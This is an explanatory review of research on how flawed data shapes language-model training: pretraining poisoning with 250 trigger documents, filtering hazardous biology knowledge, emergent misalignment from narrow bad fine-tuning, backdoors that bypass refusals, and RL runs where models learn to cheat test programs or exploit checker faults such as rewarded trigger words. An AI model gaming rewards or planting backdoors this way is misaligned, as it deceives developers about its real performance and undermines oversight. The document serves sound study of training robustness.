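A hundred poisoned documents were not enough to make the models produce gibberish after the trigger, but 250 were enough at every model size. The models still produced normal text when the trigger was absent. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035 percent of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016 percent of the largest model's. Training on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest models did not protect the largest ones.

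In another experiment, the team resumed pretraining a 6.9-billion-parameter model and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. Success again depended mainly on how many planted examples the model had seen, and hardly at all on their share of the data.

Clean text probably offers so little protection because nothing in it contradicts the poisoned documents. Thousands of correct pages contradict a false claim about boiling points, but the trigger appears only in the poisoned documents. The result therefore doesn't mean that 250 pages with ordinary factual errors would have a noticeable effect. Souly and colleagues also point out that larger models learn from fewer examples, which would offset the dilution by clean text.

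Further pretraining on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor. The team did not test whether such backdoors survive realistic post-training, and they call the earlier evidence on this inconclusive.

### Removing a subject before training

Leaving text out of pretraining can also have lasting effects. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, with and without documents on biology that could help someone cause serious harm. A list of key terms flagged about 8 percent of the pretraining documents. The strictest filter removed everything flagged, while a milder version used a small classifier to let harmless documents back into mid-training. Filtering took less than 1 percent of the training compute.

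The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on general tests. On questions about the removed subject, they did no better than chance when they had to judge each answer without seeing the alternatives.

The team then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning. The filtered models resisted 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times as much as the best safeguards added after training could withstand. Even fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid those safeguards, but the filtered models did not regain the knowledge that way.

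This protection has limits. Three hundred million tokens is only about 0.05 percent of the pretraining total, and O'Brien and colleagues do not consider it a large amount. The filtered models could still use dangerous information when the prompt supplied it.

Filtering seems to work better for knowledge than for behaviour. When other groups removed toxic and harmful text from pretraining data, their models were sometimes easier to trick after safety training than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a filter can remove precise facts because they come from a small number of documents, while a tendency such as rudeness does not depend on precise knowledge.

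They also used a language model to rewrite about 24,000 biology documents to include errors, then added the false documents to the mid-training data. This did not make the models substantially more ignorant of biology and often raised their scores on the subject, possibly because the documents made them familiar enough with it to guess better on the tests. These thousands of false documents therefore did less harm than the 250 planted ones, even though they were added later in training.

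### Narrow bad examples in fine-tuning

Wrong answers in SFT data do not always matter much. In the OpenThoughts experiments, removing reasoning traces that failed a check did not clearly improve results, probably because a trace with a wrong final answer can still contain a lot of useful reasoning.

Examples that are all bad in the same way can do much more harm. In 2025, Betley and colleagues reported that fine-tuning a model on a few thousand examples of bad behaviour on one narrow subject made it behave badly on unrelated subjects too, though more on some questions than on others. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

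Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, compared models' internal activity before and after such fine-tuning. The changes on the training prompts overlapped moderately or strongly with those on unrelated test prompts, which may explain why the bad behaviour spreads. The original model's internal response to a test question also helped predict how well the fine-tuned model would behave on it, so the outcome depends partly on earlier training.

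Zhang and colleagues tried to prevent the effect in one of these cases by using different learning schedules. They found no strong example of a model that learned the narrow task equally well but behaved better elsewhere.

Emergent misalignment looks like the harmful counterpart of LIMA's result. If a thousand consistent examples can teach a model to be helpful on almost any subject, a few thousand consistently bad ones can plausibly teach it to be harmful across a similar range of subjects.

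Adding good data does not necessarily offset bad data. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model with 8 billion parameters to refuse harmful requests except when a trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on how often this backdoor worked. The number of planted examples was again the main factor, and the same was true of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo.

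Some errors in fine-tuning data become obvious only during RL. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of faulty rewards. In one study, researchers fine-tuned six models on another model's solutions before RL. Only 1.2 percent of those solutions cheated the test program, but two of the six models started cheating within 100 steps of RL, and their real performance collapsed. Without this fine-tuning, two of eight models learned to cheat, but their real performance only levelled off. Removing the solutions that did not solve the task prevented models from learning to cheat from the fine-tuning data.

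### How much random error RL tolerates

In RL, one mistake can affect many training examples. If the answer key is wrong for one problem, attempts at that problem are misgraded on every pass, and a bug in the checking program can affect every rollout in the run.

Such faults are common. In one audit that Gupta and Joshi describe, 38.5 percent of 226,000 rejected answers were correct, usually because the checker had mishandled their language, format or notation. Checkers also differ in the kind of error they make. On MATH500, one rule-based checker rejected 10 percent of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, while a language model used as a judge rejected 16 percent of correct answers and accepted 34 percent of wrong ones.

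Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, combine both kinds of error in one number:

J = share of correct answers accepted − share of wrong answers accepted.

A perfect checker has a J of 1, and one that accepts answers at random has a J of 0. The two MATH500 checkers have J values of about 0.90 and 0.50.

In the boiling-point example with two correct answers out of eight, the advantages were 0.75 and −0.25. If the checker randomly misjudges 20 percent of correct answers and 20 percent of wrong ones, J is 0.6, and the average advantages shrink to 0.45 and −0.15. The updates still point in the right direction on average but are weaker. The model has nothing to learn from the checker when J is 0, and it learns to prefer wrong answers when J is below 0.

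In this theory, any J above 0 eventually leads to the same accuracy as a perfect checker, but real training runs end before then. Gupta and Joshi report that in Rad and colleagues' programming experiments, a model scored 20.8 with a perfect checker. With J at 0.3, it scored 16.0 when most errors were wrong rejections and 14.6 when most were wrong approvals.

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) report the most optimistic results in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*. They trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python problems and randomly reversed some of the test results. Late in training, scores were within 1 point of the run without noise at up to 20 percent noise and within about 2 points at 30 percent, but they dropped substantially at 40 percent. These estimates are uncertain, with a confidence interval at 20 percent noise that runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

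Those runs also used an unusually mild kind of noise, which reversed the rewards for all the answers in a group at once. At a noise level of 10 percent, this lowered the best score from 90.0 to 89.1, while reversing the rewards for individual answers lowered it to 86.4. One likely reason is that when every answer in a group is correct, reversing all the rewards leaves them equal, so the model learns nothing from the group. Reversing only one teaches the model to avoid a correct answer.

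Errors in an answer key are the same each time the key is used, so they do not average out. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on problems where every answer key was a wrong answer that the model itself had given. Its accuracy was 8.5 to 10 points lower than with correct keys, and no better than when any answer in the right format earned a reward. When 10 percent of the keys were wrong, accuracy was about 1.5 points lower than with correct keys.

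The model already tended to make these particular mistakes, so it earned about two and a half times as much reward with the wrong keys as with the correct ones. With half the keys wrong, models trained with five algorithms meant to make RL more stable or robust all scored 3 to 7 points lower than a model trained with ordinary GRPO and correct keys.

Zhu and Kang also tested the effect of mistakes made by people. They took 600 examples from a dataset for turning questions into database queries and found errors in 372 of them. Five models with 32 to 685 billion parameters were 5.7 to 12.1 percent less accurate when trained on the original examples than on the corrected ones. This is good evidence for checking RL data by hand, at least when the dataset is small and more than half of its examples contain errors.

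### Errors that a model can exploit

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) built particular faults into a checker for sums of decimal numbers. Their two models started at about 20 percent accuracy and reached about 90 percent when trained with a correct checker.

| Fault in the checker | Effect on training |
|---|---|
| Random errors | slower, but usually a similar final accuracy |
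| Rejects correct answers in a common format | slower, then a similar final accuracy |
| Accepts answers close to the correct one | accuracy levels off too low |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | accuracy levels off at 64 percent |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | accuracy falls to 0.6 percent |

Even when the checker wrongly rejected a very large number of answers, the models learned to avoid those rejections. When it rejected every answer in English, a Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese and then improved at arithmetic.

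The two trigger words had different effects because of what the models wrote along with them. With "Certainly", they opened their answers with the word and then mostly worked through the sum correctly. With "python", they wrote a program they could not run, then gave an arbitrary number as the answer. The checker rewarded this as much as a correct answer, so the models stopped doing the arithmetic.

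Egashira and colleagues measure this difference by taking the answers that contain a pattern and averaging the advantage a correct checker would have given them. If the pattern is common at the start and its average is negative, training tends to collapse. If the average is positive, accuracy usually levels off. Rare patterns with a negative average tend to disappear before the model can exploit them.

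A checker's initial error rate is a poor guide to the results of training. In one test, accepting near misses on only one side of the correct answer caused fewer errors at first than accepting them on both sides. It still led to worse results, probably because it pushed the models towards consistently high or low answers.

These faults were artificial, but real checkers fail in similar ways. Gupta and Joshi describe a language-model judge that sometimes approved answers just because they opened with a phrase that sounded like reasoning. By the end, 94 percent of the trained model's outputs were "Thought Process:".

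In Egashira and colleagues' tests, using a correct checker every tenth step was enough to turn most plateaus into delays, but preventing the "python" collapse required one every second step. In most cases, the models kept using the trigger but learned to combine it with correct working.

### Why random rewards improved some models

Some models have improved even when the reward contained no information about correctness. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with five kinds of reward and measured the gains on MATH500.

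| What earned a reward | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's most common answer to the problem | 27.1 |
| An answer selected because it was wrong | 24.1 |
| Nothing in particular (a random half of attempts) | 21.4 |
| Any answer in a box | 13.8 |

Zhu and Kang checked the dataset in the third row and found that at least 16 percent of its "wrong" answers were correct. However, this can't explain the gain from random rewards.

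Llama and OLMo models mostly stayed the same or got worse with random and wrong rewards, so the explanation probably involves something that Qwen models learned before RL. One candidate is a habit of writing Python code, without running it, while solving maths problems. Qwen2.5-Math-7B was right 61 percent of the time when it did this and 28 percent when it did not. Training raised the share of answers with code from 65 percent to over 90 percent. In Egashira and colleagues' experiment, however, rewarding a similar habit ruined the models because the code replaced correct arithmetic.

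Random rewards could strengthen a model's existing habits because of clipping, GRPO's limit on how much one update can change a token's probability. According to the ICML 2026 version of *Spurious Rewards*, this limit introduces a bias that can reinforce those habits.

Another explanation is that the model saw the test problems in pretraining (contamination), as Qwen2.5-7B's completions of AMC 2023 problems suggested. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran the same kind of test on MATH500, giving models the first 60 percent of each problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 54.6 percent of the problems word for word, and Llama 3.1 8B completed 3.8 percent. Neither model completed any problems from a newer set. The researchers then trained the Qwen model on newly generated arithmetic problems. It improved steadily with correct rewards, didn't improve reliably with random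 ones, and quickly got worse when only wrong answers were rewarded.

Contamination may not be the whole explanation. Gupta and Joshi consider the question open and cite *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) for evidence that the clipping bias is too small to matter and that some models outside the Qwen family also improve. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) reports RL experiments on checkpoints from different stages of a model's training. The earliest barely improved with any reward, and later ones improved with correct rewards. Random rewards led to high accuracy only in some runs started from mid-training checkpoints, which suggests that random rewards bring out abilities the model already has.

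These gains are poor evidence that accurate rewards are unnecessary. On AIME 2025, whose problems are newer than the models, rewards not based on the correct answer changed Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by between −0.4 and 4.5 points, and rewards based on it did clearly better. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's review that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family, so the problem also affects the wider literature.

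### Comparing the stages

The harm from a single bad example depends on the kind of error as well as the stage. The 250 planted documents had their intended effect in a training set as large as about 155 million documents of the same length, so a pretraining example can have far more effect than its share of the data suggests. In RL, one error can affect many attempts. Zhu and Kang's database runs sampled 16 answers to each question on each of ten passes, so one wrong answer key could affect the grading of 160 attempts. A fault in Egashira and colleagues' checker could affect all 128,000 rollouts in a run.

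Choices made early in training can last longer than later ones. O'Brien and colleagues filtered knowledge out of the data before training, and the model still lacked it after fine-tuning that quickly undid safeguards added later. The evidence on backdoors is less clear, since the language-switching backdoor faded with training on clean data. Errors made in the final stage can't be corrected by later training because there is none.

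Errors in later training stages are usually easier to repair. Removing a document's influence after pretraining may require training the model again from the beginning, whereas an SFT run takes so little GPU time by comparison that a developer can fix the data and repeat the run. RL datasets are often small enough to correct at the source. Gupta and Joshi report that repairing the 18 worst sets of tests in one programming dataset removed about half of its wrong approvals. Another project used an automated process to fix 9 of 11 exploitable programming tasks for $3.60.

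None of these experiments compares the damage from the same error at different stages of one model's training. Souly and colleagues come closest. They put language-switching backdoors in the pretraining of one model and the fine-tuning of another, but the two models are too different for a fair comparison. A direct test would add the same bad examples to pretraining in one copy of a model and to SFT in another, put both through the same RL, and measure how much of the error remained. Extending the test to errors in RL would be harder, because they come from the reward and not from examples that the model imitates.
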